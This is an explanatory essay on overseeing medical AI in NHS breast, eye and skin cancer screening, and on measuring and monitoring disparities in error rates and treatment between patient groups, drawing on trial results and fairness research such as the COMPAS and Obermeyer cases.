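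Missed cancers are found only between screens, as interval cancers, or at the next screen. Swedish women normally return after 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The last women joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. A programme that replaced its AI system today would need about as long to obtain the same evidence about the new one.

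### England: one reader, the AI and the arbiters

English breast screening normally uses two human readers, and further readers arbitrate when the two disagree. Some centres also arbitrate when both want to recall the woman. Researchers from Google and the NHS tested a version in which Google's AI replaces the second reader, the two readings are independent, and the arbiters see both opinions.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran an AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. With 39 months of follow-up, they counted a cancer as missed even if it appeared only at the next screen three years later, which makes sensitivity look low for both the AI and the human readers. The AI found 54% of the cancers with a false-positive rate of 5.7%, and the first human reader found 44%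 with a rate of 4.8%. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two human readers had found.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage remains after arbitration. The study used mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases. The study did not affect the women's care, because their real outcomes were already known.

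Most of the AI's advantage disappeared after arbitration. In 371 of the women, cancer had appeared only after the original screen, either between screens or at the next one. The AI and the first reader flagged 124 of these women before arbitration, while the two human readers flagged 51. After arbitration, the programme would have recalled 31 with AI and 21 without it. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. Screening with AI was therefore about as accurate as screening without it, but it did not clearly find cancer earlier.

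The arbiters had overruled the AI and kept 2,400 women from recall. Of these, 93 had cancer, or about one in 26, compared with one in five of the women recalled under the AI arrangement. If the arbiters had always deferred to the AI, they would have sent the other 2,307 women, who did not have cancer, for tests.

Some of the 93 overrides were also less wrong than they appear. Warren and colleagues knew the exact position of the cancer in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place, so a recall might have led to tests on healthy tissue. In another 24 women the AI had marked only the cancer, and those overrides appear to have lost a real chance to detect it. The arbiters could compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI did not use, and an area that has not changed for three years is usually less worrying. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images,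 compared with half of all women sent to arbitration in the AI arrangement.

Warren and colleagues could identify these 93 women only because most of the mammograms dated from 2016 and the later cancers were on record. A hospital using the system now would have to wait more than three years to learn which overrides had delayed a woman's diagnosis. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers the eventual outcomes so that they can learn when to trust the AI.

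The arrangement cuts reading work by less than half. The AI could not process 8.7% of cases, such as those of women with breast implants, and these still need two human readers. Counting these cases, first and second readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and 22% at the centre that arbitrates every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by about 40%.

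Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI silently on 9,266 current mammograms at 12 London sites. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They had set the AI's thresholds using mammograms from 2016, and the machines, patients and readers' habits had all changed since. After about two weeks they raised the thresholds, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Their target was an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. One service just met this target, but the other was still more than five points above. Recall rates revealed the problem quickly, but they don't measure how many cancers the new thresholds miss, and even two months of data were too few to compare ethnic groups.

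AI can also add human review rather than remove it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a live test in which the AI sent 1,345 cases for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer, or about one additional cancer for every 122 extra reviews. Most of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases and still picked up ten of the 11 cancers. As in the London study, readers dismissed many of the cases the AI had flagged after looking at earlier mammograms. Only later diagnoses can show whether they were right about the 1,290 women they did not recall.

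A much larger British trial, EDITH, will compare human readers with and without AI among 660,000 women. According to the University of Warwick, a human expert will read every image, human arbiters will make the final decisions, and researchers will follow the women for four years after their screening episode ends. EDITH should therefore show how well readers work with AI, but it will not test AI reading images on its own. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial and warns that the technology will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

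### Eye screening: nine in ten cleared cases without a human grade

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause sight loss if it isn't treated in time. The UK therefore offers eye photographs every one or two years to everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over. In England, a primary grader looks at all the photographs. A secondary grader checks those the primary grader considered abnormal and a random 10% of those considered normal. If the two disagree, a third grader usually decides. Photographs that show the most severe damage, or that nobody can grade, go straight to a senior grader.

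In 2024 the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS on screening, received a proposal to replace England's primary grader with AI. Human graders would see the photographs that the AI classed as diseased or ungradable, and a random 10% of those it classed as normal. No human would grade the rest, whereas most normal-looking photographs now get only one human grade.

The 10% sample combines active and passive oversight. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom have disease serious enough to need referral or closer surveillance, and the AI finds 95% of them and misses 250. About 25 of those missed will fall into the random sample, where a grader can correct the error before the result goes out. The other 225 will be told they need not return for a year, or for two years if their previous screen was also clear. But if graders recognise all 25, the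 programme can multiply by ten to estimate that the AI missed about 250 people. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be between about 160 and 370.

This estimate is available within weeks, because a trained grader can usually see retinopathy in the same photograph that the AI assessed. Breast screening cannot produce one as quickly, because a second look at the earlier mammogram cannot find interval cancers that were invisible on it. If both the grader and the AI miss disease, a programme that relies on the sample will not learn of it until the patient returns.

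The UK National Screening Committee's external review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (March 2026), found enough evidence to test AI in the NHS but not enough to adopt it. Accuracy varied widely between products. Of eight systems compared in North East London, only three matched human graders at detecting disease that needed referral, and all three raised more false alarms than the graders. The review found no British study of cost-effectiveness since 2020, no randomised trial of the proposed pathway and no study of whether AI grading reduced sight loss.

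False alarms matter because secondary graders have to review them. If most of the eyes that the AI flags are healthy, graders may start to dismiss its flags too readily, though there is little evidence on whether this happens. The review suggests that a test in the NHS could use AI either to replace the primary grader or to filter cases beforehand. With AI as a filter, most of the cases it cleared would still get no human grade, but flagged cases would go through all the usual human checks. This would save less work than replacing the primary grader, but it would give the programme one more chance to remove false alarms.

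The review also suggests enlarging the 10% sample, at least temporarily. Doubling it would take more of graders' time, but in the example above they would see 50 of the 250 missed people instead of 25, and the estimate of the rest would be more precise. This seems the most useful of the review's safeguards because it improves both forms of oversight. The review also calls for results for each centre and for groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity, and for continued monitoring because manufacturers regularly update their systems.

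In Scotland, software called iGradingM sorts eye photographs first and sends them to a human grader only if it classes them as ungradable or as showing some retinopathy. The UK National Screening Committee's review rated the software as less sensitive than human graders in detecting any retinopathy. This is a limited concern because "any retinopathy" includes early changes that need no treatment, and patients will be screened again, but the software's long use does not prove that it is as good as the people it replaced.

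The UK National Screening Committee opened a consultation on the review in May 2026 and closed it on 3 August. At that point, it did not recommend automated grading in the eye screening programme (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It appears to have made no new recommendation by early December 2026.

### Skin: discharge without a doctor's review

DERM, an AI system made by the British company Skin Analytics, can send some patients home without a dermatologist seeing their case. Unlike patients in the breast and eye programmes, DERM's patients all have a suspicious mole or patch of skin, and a GP has already referred them for possible cancer.

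NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, describes how DERM works. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens and upload the pictures. DERM then assigns the lesion to one of seven types, from melanoma to benign. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the most serious. A dermatologist reviews the pictures of any lesion labelled as cancer or pre-cancer and decides what to do. If the label is benign, the clinic can discharge the patient from the urgent cancer pathway, with advice on what to watch for.

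Clinics can add a *second read*, in which a clinician checks a case that the AI has already assessed. If a dermatologist reads every case, she can correct both false alarms and missed cancers before the patient hears the result. In autonomous use she can still correct false alarms, but she never sees a cancer that DERM labelled benign. Reading every case also removes most of the saving in work, because the dermatologist does much the same work as in a teledermatology service without AI.

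In its HTE24 assessment, NICE conditionally recommended DERM for three years while the NHS gathers more evidence. Its committee had at first recommended only further research. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* welcomes the final recommendation and advises sites to consider starting with a second read. They can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Patients should receive information and give consent before DERM analyses their pictures.

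The NHS is under pressure to save dermatologists' time. GPs referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited longer than the 28-day target to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out. NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of cases, which would be around 195,000 people a year if every referral went through it.

A second read by the company's own dermatologist costs £17, or £3.3 million for 195,000 people. If one in 1,000 of the lesions labelled benign is cancer and the dermatologist recognises 80% of those, she would find 156 cancers at about £21,000 each, plus the cost of seeing any healthy people she called in. If only one in 10,000 were cancer, each cancer found would cost about £210,000. Whether to drop the second read therefore depends heavily on how often a benign label is wrong.

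That figure is hard to establish. NHS England reports from NICE's assessment that DERM "may be able to" detect cancer about as accurately as a dermatologist working from images or in person. That caution is justified because patients whom DERM discharges do not normally have a biopsy, so verification bias can hide the cancers it misses. Autonomous use makes this worse by removing the dermatologist who might have ordered a biopsy.

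The company that makes DERM charges £30 per referral, and a review by NHS teledermatology staff adds £8.20. The company cuts the total by £2.30 if the NHS shares later biopsy results, which are useful for monitoring but come mainly from patients whom DERM did not clear.

Hospitals are to collect the new evidence together with Skin Analytics, which has an interest in a favourable result. The company can also supply the dermatologist who checks its product. She may be conscientious, but she lacks the structural independence that Baum and Laux recommend for someone reviewing a system's overall performance. NHS England plans an independent group to advise hospitals on what data to collect and how to design their studies. That group should ask hospitals to check later cancer records for discharged patients, since this would reveal missed cancers that neither a biopsy list nor a dermatologist's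 review can show.

Tracing a missed skin cancer takes time. A discharged patient may notice a change within months and go back to the GP. This is one advantage over breast screening, where the patient usually cannot see what the AI missed. But being told that the lesion is benign may delay the patient's return, and some people cannot easily watch a mole on their own back. The hospital may learn of the error much later than the patient does, or never if another hospital makes the diagnosis.

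The rule for switching to autonomous use does not solve this problem. "Local confidence in implementation practices" can mean that staff take usable photographs and send the right letters. A single site can check those things in a few weeks, but it will see too few missed cancers to judge DERM's accuracy for itself. Agreement between DERM and the dermatologists during the second-read period would offer some reassurance, although both could be wrong.

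NHS England wants the second read to continue for the full three years for patients with black or brown skin. DERM has so far performed similarly in these groups and overall, but they make up fewer of the cases and skin cancer is rarer in them, so a similar result based on few cancers could hide a serious weakness. Keeping a dermatologist in these cases is sensible because she can protect patients while there are too few data to show whether the AI is safe. Her reviews alone will not show this, because the NHS also needs to know which of the patients she agreed to discharge later turned out to have cancer.

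## Measuring disparities in errors and in treatment

The claim that DERM performs similarly for patients of every skin colour could mean that, in each group, it finds the same share of cancers, raises false alarms for the same share of healthy people, or is equally likely to be right when it labels something as cancer. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a monitoring team has to decide which difference to measure before it can say whether there is a disparity.

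### Five measures

For each measure, the team calculates a rate within each group and then compares the groups.

| Measure | Calculation within each group | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | False positives ÷ everyone without the disease | Healthy people in one group face more unnecessary tests and worry |
| Sensitivity | True positives ÷ everyone with the disease | The system misses more of the sick people in one group |
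| Positive predictive value (PPV) | True positives ÷ everyone flagged | A flag is more often wrong in one group |
| Referral rate | People referred ÷ everyone screened | One group gets more attention, whether or not it needs more |
| Treatment rate at equal need | People treated ÷ everyone with the same need | One group goes without care that equally ill people in the other group receive |

The referral rate is the easiest measure to calculate because it needs no reference standard, but the hardest to interpret. If a disease is twice as common in one group, that group should have a higher referral rate, and equal rates would suggest that the system is missing people. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a task that resembles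 screening for disease.

### Eight systems and the same photographs

The best data on these gaps in eye screening come from *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight AI systems on photographs from about 200,000 screening visits in North East London. White patients made 32% of the visits, Black patients 17% and South Asian patients 39%. The reference standard was the final human grade. "Referable" disease meant moderate or worse retinopathy, or damage to the macula, the centre of the retina.

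| System | False-positive rate, White | False-positive rate, Black | Difference (points) | Ratio, Black to White | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DRISTi | 54.4% | 37.8% | −16.6 | 0.69 | 91.0% | 83.9% |
| EyeArt | 35.8% | 48.1% | +12.3 | 1.34 | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 62.4% | 56.7% | −5.7 | 0.91 | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| MONA | 10.0% | 16.3% | +6.3 | 1.63 | 82.5% | 84.0% |
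| NEC | 70.5% | 69.3% | −1.2 | 0.98 | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| OphtAI | 25.2% | 26.7% | +1.5 | 1.06 | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Remidio | 17.2% | 21.8% | +4.6 | 1.27 | 87.8% | 85.3% |
| Retmarker | 32.5% | 23.6% | −8.9 | 0.73 | 87.6% | 80.3% |

The false-positive rates are high partly because the study counted a photograph as flagged if the system found any sign of retinopathy or could not assess it. Many people with mild retinopathy need no referral, so flagging them counts as a false positive here. The sensitivities exclude photographs the human graders could not grade.

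EyeArt has a larger gap than MONA when the gap is measured as the difference between the false-alarm rates for Black and White patients, but a smaller one when it is measured as their ratio. The difference is the better guide to how many people a gap affects. In 1,000 visits by Black patients without referable disease, EyeArt raises 123 more false alarms than it would at its rate for White patients, and MONA raises 63 more. The ratio is more useful when errors are rare. If a system wrongly flags 0.1% of one group and 0.3% of another, the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, but people in the second group are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

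A ratio also depends on which outcome the team counts. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, describe a rule of thumb from US employment law, under which no group's acceptance rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. Suppose a team applied this rule to the share of patients without referable disease whom the system correctly clears. EyeArt clears 51.9% of Black patients and 64.2% of White patients, a ratio of 81%, so it would just pass. MONA would pass easily, at 93%, but its ratio would look worse than EyeArt's if the team counted false alarms instead.

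The 80% rule does not work for rare errors. A system that wrongly flagged 1.3% of healthy people in one group and 3.3% in another would pass with a score of 98%, although the second group's false-alarm rate was two and a half times the first's. The safest approach is to publish the rate for each group, so that readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio, and to decide in advance which of the two will trigger an investigation.

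A low false-positive rate for a group can come with a high rate of missed disease. DRISTi raised far fewer false alarms for Black patients than for White patients, but it also missed 16.1% of Black patients with referable disease, compared with 9.0% of White patients. It seems to have been less likely to flag Black patients' photographs whether or not they showed disease. OphtAI's false-positive rates were almost equal for the two groups, but it missed 12.6% of Black patients with referable disease and 7.6% of White patients, and a team that monitored only false alarms would have missed this disparity.

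Overall figures can hide the same problem. The English programme considers a human grader's sensitivity adequate only if it is above 85%. DRISTi's overall sensitivity of 87.2% would meet that standard, but its sensitivity for Black patients would not.

### Comparing like with like

Differences between patients can explain part of a gap in false-positive rates. Suppose a system flags 25% of people with no retinopathy and 80% of people with mild retinopathy, whatever their ethnicity. In one group, 20% of the people without referable disease have mild retinopathy, so the system flags 36% of them. In another group, 40% have it, so the system flags 47%. The false-positive rates differ by 11 percentage points even though the system flags people with the same severity of retinopathy at the same rate in both groups.

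Figures in the study's *Supplementary appendix* show that this explains little of EyeArt's gap. Among visits without referable disease, 21.6% of White patients and 23.4% of Black patients had mild retinopathy. If mild retinopathy had been as common among the Black patients as among the White patients, EyeArt would have flagged 47.1% of the Black patients instead of 48.1%, which accounts for only about one of the 12.3 points. The gap persists in eyes where the graders saw no retinopathy. EyeArt flagged 36.2% of these eyes among Black patients and 23.2% among White patients.

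Age does not explain the gap either. EyeArt raised more false alarms for people aged 75 or over (56%) than for those aged 45 to 59 (33%), and the White patients were older on average, so age alone should have given them slightly more false alarms. DRISTi also flagged older people more often, so age may explain some of its higher rate for White patients. But if its false-positive rate at each age had been the same in both groups, the gap would have been only about three points instead of 16.6.

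Rudnicka and colleagues mention that the amount of pigment in the retina may affect image quality. The reference standard could also be wrong. Human graders miss about 11% of mild retinopathy, so some of the "false" alarms may have been correct. To find out, a team could ask specialists to regrade a sample of flagged and unflagged photographs from each group without seeing the AI's answers.

### When a gap in false alarms matters

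Rudnicka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the systems performed equitably, because they give most weight to finding serious disease. Each system's sensitivity for moderate-to-severe retinopathy and for proliferative retinopathy, the most serious form, typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. They had sized the study to measure detection of proliferative disease with about equal precision in the three main ethnic groups, but they set no comparable standard for false alarms.

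This priority makes sense for the proposed use of the systems. A flag would only send the photographs to a human grader, who could clear the patient without calling her back, but a patient whose proliferative disease is missed could lose her sight.

Chouldechova's analysis of criminal sentencing offers a way to weigh such gaps. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average extra penalty for one group is that amount multiplied by the gap in how often the system applies the label. The same calculation works for false alarms:

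**average extra harm = harm from one false alarm × gap in false-positive rates**

In a breast screening programme with false-positive rates of 1.3% for one group and 3.3% for another, the second group has two more false alarms per 100 healthy women. If nobody corrects them, those women will go for further tests, and some will have a biopsy. With EyeArt's gap, a grader looks at the photographs of 12 more people in every 100. Most patients would surely prefer EyeArt's gap, although it is six times as large. A second look may help, because a human grader could notice something the AI was not designed to detect.

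But this reassurance depends on graders correcting the false alarms equally well in both groups, which the AI's own error rates don't measure. If the programme later let the AI refer patients directly to hospital, the gap would become 12 extra hospital referrals per 100 people, and the team would have to judge it again.

The finding on serious disease has an important exception in patients who had moderate-to-severe retinopathy without damage to the macula. Among them, DRISTi flagged 96.7% of White patients but only 86.3% of Black patients. These groups were small (299 and 161 visits), but the difference is too wide to attribute to chance. The gap is only about three percentage points in Rudnicka and colleagues' headline figures, which combine these patients with those who also had macular damage, nearly all of whom DRISTi flagged.

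Four of the eight systems raised more false alarms for Black patients and the other four raised more for White patients, so the technology as a whole shows no consistent bias in false alarms against either group. But a screening programme's patients are exposed to the errors of the system it buys, so any disparity in that system still affects them.

### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

A team usually can't close every gap, because the measures are mathematically linked. Suppose there are two groups of 100,000 people, and 600 people in the first group (0.6%) and 300 in the second (0.3%) have the disease. The system's sensitivity is 80% and its PPV is 24% in both groups.

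The first group matches the earlier screening example, in which the false-positive rate is about 1.5%. In the second group, the system finds 240 of the 300 people with the disease. If those 240 are 24% of its flags, it flagged 1,000 people, and 760 of the flags are false alarms. Among the 99,700 people without the disease, that is a false-positive rate of about 0.76%, about half the first group's rate.

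Chouldechova expresses this as a formula, in which *p* is the prevalence, the share of the group that has the disease:

**false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity**

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that a programme can still equalise PPV and sensitivity, but may have to accept a large gap in false-positive rates when prevalence differs a lot. If the system instead had the first group's false-positive rate in both groups, with the same sensitivity, only about 14% of its flags in the second group would be correct.

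Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for systems that give a probability rather than a yes or a no. They consider three conditions:

- Scores should be *calibrated* in each group, so that 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the disease.
- People without the disease should have the same average score in both groups.
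- People with the disease should also have the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if prevalence is the same in both groups. It can come close only if one of those situations nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so a hospital can't avoid the conflict by replacing the AI with a panel of doctors.

A programme can choose which gaps to close by giving each group its own threshold. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example in which prevalence is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With a threshold of 0.50 for both groups, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the system misses 28.2% of positive cases in group A and 52.6% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates close to group A's.

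However, group B's PPV then falls from 68.5% to about 54%, and someone with a 40% risk would be flagged in group B but not in group A. In screening, the change may be worth making if it finds many more sick people in group B, but the programme would have to explain why two people with the same risk receive different advice.

### Whether prevalence excuses the gap

The dispute over these measures began with COMPAS, the risk score in the Wisconsin sentencing case. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal PPV had to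 have unequal error rates.

Defenders of such a score can attribute its unequal error rates to the groups' circumstances rather than to bias in the score. In a group with a higher reoffending rate, even people who do not reoffend may have more of the characteristics that the score treats as signs of risk. More of them will then cross a threshold that is the same for everyone. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues on philosophical grounds against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. Long also notes that reoffending rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups, so the question concerns sex as well as race.

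Chouldechova replies that people still suffer the consequences. If a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants will receive longer sentences on average than White defendants. This is true whatever causes the gap, though the cause may affect who is to blame and how to fix it.

The difference in prevalence may also result from unfairness. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a lender that approves equal shares of the disabled and non-disabled applicants who would repay. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and the lender's equal approval rates would not reveal that discrimination.

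MONA's results illustrate a further problem with the argument from prevalence. Excluding photographs that nobody could grade, referable disease was present in 14.9% of visits by Black patients and 9.6% of visits by White patients. MONA's sensitivity was similar in the two groups, as was its PPV (47.5% for Black patients and 46.8% for White patients). Putting these figures into Chouldechova's formula gives false-positive rates of 16.3% for Black patients and 10.0% for White patients, exactly as observed, but this match does not show that prevalence caused the gap.

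But the formula only describes how the figures are related. A system does not have to flag a larger share of people without referable disease when prevalence is higher. If MONA had wrongly flagged 10% of them in both groups, its PPV would have been about 60% for Black patients instead of 47.5%. Among patients in whom graders saw no retinopathy, MONA flagged 6.5% of Black patients and 2.6% of White patients. Differences in mild disease explain less than one percentage point of its overall gap. The rest must have another cause, which a team that blamed prevalence would not look for.

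Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that equal error rates are a meaningful measure, but that any fairness measure should serve at most as a diagnostic, a sign that the whole decision-making system may be discriminating, and never as a constraint the algorithm has to satisfy. Equal error rates would not have made COMPAS acceptable to people who object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit. Narayanan's position suits monitoring well. A hospital that finds a gap in error rates should investigate it rather than automatically change the threshold, which could hide a fault in the camera or the reference standard.

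### When the system predicts the wrong thing

All these error rates rest on the assumption that the reference standard records what matters for the programme. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used algorithm for which that assumption was false. American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people a year.

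The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while those between the 55th and 96th percentiles might qualify, depending on their doctor's advice. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, although the score was supposed to show who needed help.

The algorithm predicted medical costs, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar bills. A monitoring team that used cost as its reference standard could therefore have called the algorithm unbiased. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients' health instead and found that, among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

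The explanation is that Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them. The gap averaged $1,801 a year in the study, which covered nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital, according to Healthcare Dive. HealthExec quotes the researchers' finding that Black patients had lower medical expenses than White patients in similar health.

Suppose that two patients are equally ill and that the programme admits anyone with predicted costs above $9,000. The White patient's care will cost $10,000. The Black patient's will cost $1,801 less, or $8,199, because she has more difficulty seeing a doctor. If an algorithm predicts both amounts perfectly, the programme will admit only the White patient. The algorithm has made no errors if the team's reference standard is "costs more than $9,000", but if the standard is illness, it has missed someone who needed help as much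 as the patient admitted.

Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how many people this affected. According to NIHCM, a US health policy foundation, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

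The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. This version reduced bias by 84% according to HealthExec and by 86% according to Chicago Booth. Changing a threshold could not have corrected the ranking of patients, because the algorithm would still have ranked them by cost instead of by how sick they were.

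### Comparing treatment at equal need

A *treatment disparity* is a difference between groups in the care received by people with the same need. To measure it, a team sorts patients by need and then compares the groups within each level:

**treatment gap = share of group A treated at a given level of need − share of group B treated at the same level**

The measure of need must not depend on how much care people have already received. If a team compared only patients with similar past spending, it would treat the sick Black patient in the example as having the same need as a healthier White patient, and the gap would not appear in its figures. Counting diagnosed illnesses is better but imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues strengthened their case by also looking for signs of uncontrolled illness.

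Unequal access to care can also make verification bias worse in one group than in another. Suppose an AI finds 80 of the 100 people with cancer in each of two groups. Later tests reveal 15 of the 20 missed cancers in the group with good access to doctors, but only five of the 20 in the other group. The sensitivity calculated from the hospital's records is then 84% for the first group and 94% for the second, so the AI appears to work better for the group whose missed cancers are less likely to be found.

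A treatment disparity can also exist when the AI's error rates are equal and the hospital has measured them correctly. Suppose an AI finds 80% of cancers in both groups, but 95% of the patients it finds in one group are treated, compared with 80% in the other. Then 76% of all people with cancer in the first group are treated, compared with 64% in the second. The cause might be a clinic that opens only during working hours, or a letter in a language the patient cannot read. Retraining the AI would not help, but an evening clinic or a translated letter might.

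## Running a disparity monitor over time

An AI system that works equally well for two groups when a hospital installs it may not do so five years later. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models for ten years. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for everyone, but it fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, which a check at launch could not have shown.

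To catch such changes, a monitoring team has to choose which groups to compare, determine who belongs to each, set a tolerance, calculate how many cases it needs, decide how to test the figures repeatedly, and name someone to act on alarms. It should do all this before seeing any results, because otherwise it can pick the grouping or limit that makes its system look good.

### Choosing the groups

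A monitor can miss a disparity if its groups are too broad, but narrower groups may contain too few people to measure one. According to *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records*, UK health records have hundreds of codes for ethnicity, but researchers usually collapse them into five or six categories, partly to get large enough samples. If a system works poorly for Bangladeshi patients, its results for "Asian" patients as a whole could then still look adequate.

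Dividing patients into four ethnic groups, five age bands and two sexes produces 40 combinations, and most programmes will have very few patients in some of them. Even with 1.7 million operations, Davis and colleagues compared only Black patients with White patients and women with men. Native American patients had 11,396 operations in the follow-up period, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, about three would die each quarter, far too few to measure how well a model predicts deaths.

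A team would do better to formally test a few groups where it has some reason to expect a problem, and to look through the other combinations once a year for possible disparities to investigate.

### Missing, wrong and late data

About 15% of NHS emergency care records lack a valid ethnicity, according to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*. Most of these are marked "Not Known" or "Not Stated". A hospital can fill some gaps from a patient's other records. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* found that using each person's most recent or most frequent entry gave a stated ethnicity to more than six million extra people in one English dataset. The choice between the two methods made little difference.

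Recorded ethnicity can also be wrong, and more often for minorities. *Quality of ethnicity data within Scottish health records and implications of misclassification* compares health records with the census and reports that the records misclassified 5.1% of the White Scottish majority but between 12.5% and 69.1% of people in each minority group. Gypsy/Traveller people had a 68% higher risk of severe COVID-19 than the majority when ethnicity was taken from the census. Their risk appeared to be 27% lower when it was taken from the health records, although that estimate was very uncertain.

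Organisations that cannot ask about race sometimes infer it. The usual American method starts with how common a surname is in each racial group, then adjusts for the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the resulting errors mix the groups together and so tend to shrink the measured gap between them. Suppose the true false-positive rates are 1.3% in a larger group and 3.3% in a group one-ninth its size. If 30% of the people labelled as the smaller group really belong to the larger one, and the same number are mislabelled the other way, the measured rates will be about 1.4% and 2.7%, reducing the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.3.

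Errors can also exaggerate a gap, because the method makes more mistakes in some neighbourhoods than in others, and neighbourhoods differ in income and other factors. The inference is very inaccurate for some groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets that relied partly on such methods misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

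Disparity figures can be wrong when data on race arrive late. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, studied the records of more than five million American patients. Many patients' race was missing at first and added at a later visit, and the delays differed between racial groups. At individual practices, figures calculated before the data arrived were often wrong by 10 percentage points or more, and inferring the missing race did little to correct them. The best remedy is to ask patients their race when they register. Until a hospital does this reliably, its team should recalculate old figures as late entries come in, to learn how much this month's figures are likely to change.

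### Setting a tolerance

The best-known tolerance is the 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, from US employment law. It ignores how many applicants each acceptance rate is based on. Suppose a lender approves half of its applicants overall. If it approves three of the ten applicants from a small group, that group's approval rate is 60% of the overall rate and the lender fails, although chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in six. The lender would pass if it approved 41% of 10,000 applicants from another group, because that rate is 82% of the overall rate, but chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

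In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed threshold with a statistical test. For large groups, they calculate a confidence interval for the gap (the range of values that fit the data) and report a violation if it excludes zero. For small groups, they use a Bayesian method, which combines the counts with a weak starting assumption. They also calculate when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. For example, if a system refuses 90% of all applicants, it could refuse every member of a group of 34 without the test detecting a disadvantage.

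A test against zero has the opposite weakness in a large programme, where it will detect gaps too small to matter. It is better to compare the whole confidence interval with a tolerance. If the tolerance is one percentage point, there are three possible conclusions:

| Confidence interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2.6 points | The gap exceeds the tolerance |
| −0.2 to 0.5 points | The gap is within the tolerance |
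| −0.5 to 3.0 points | Unresolved |

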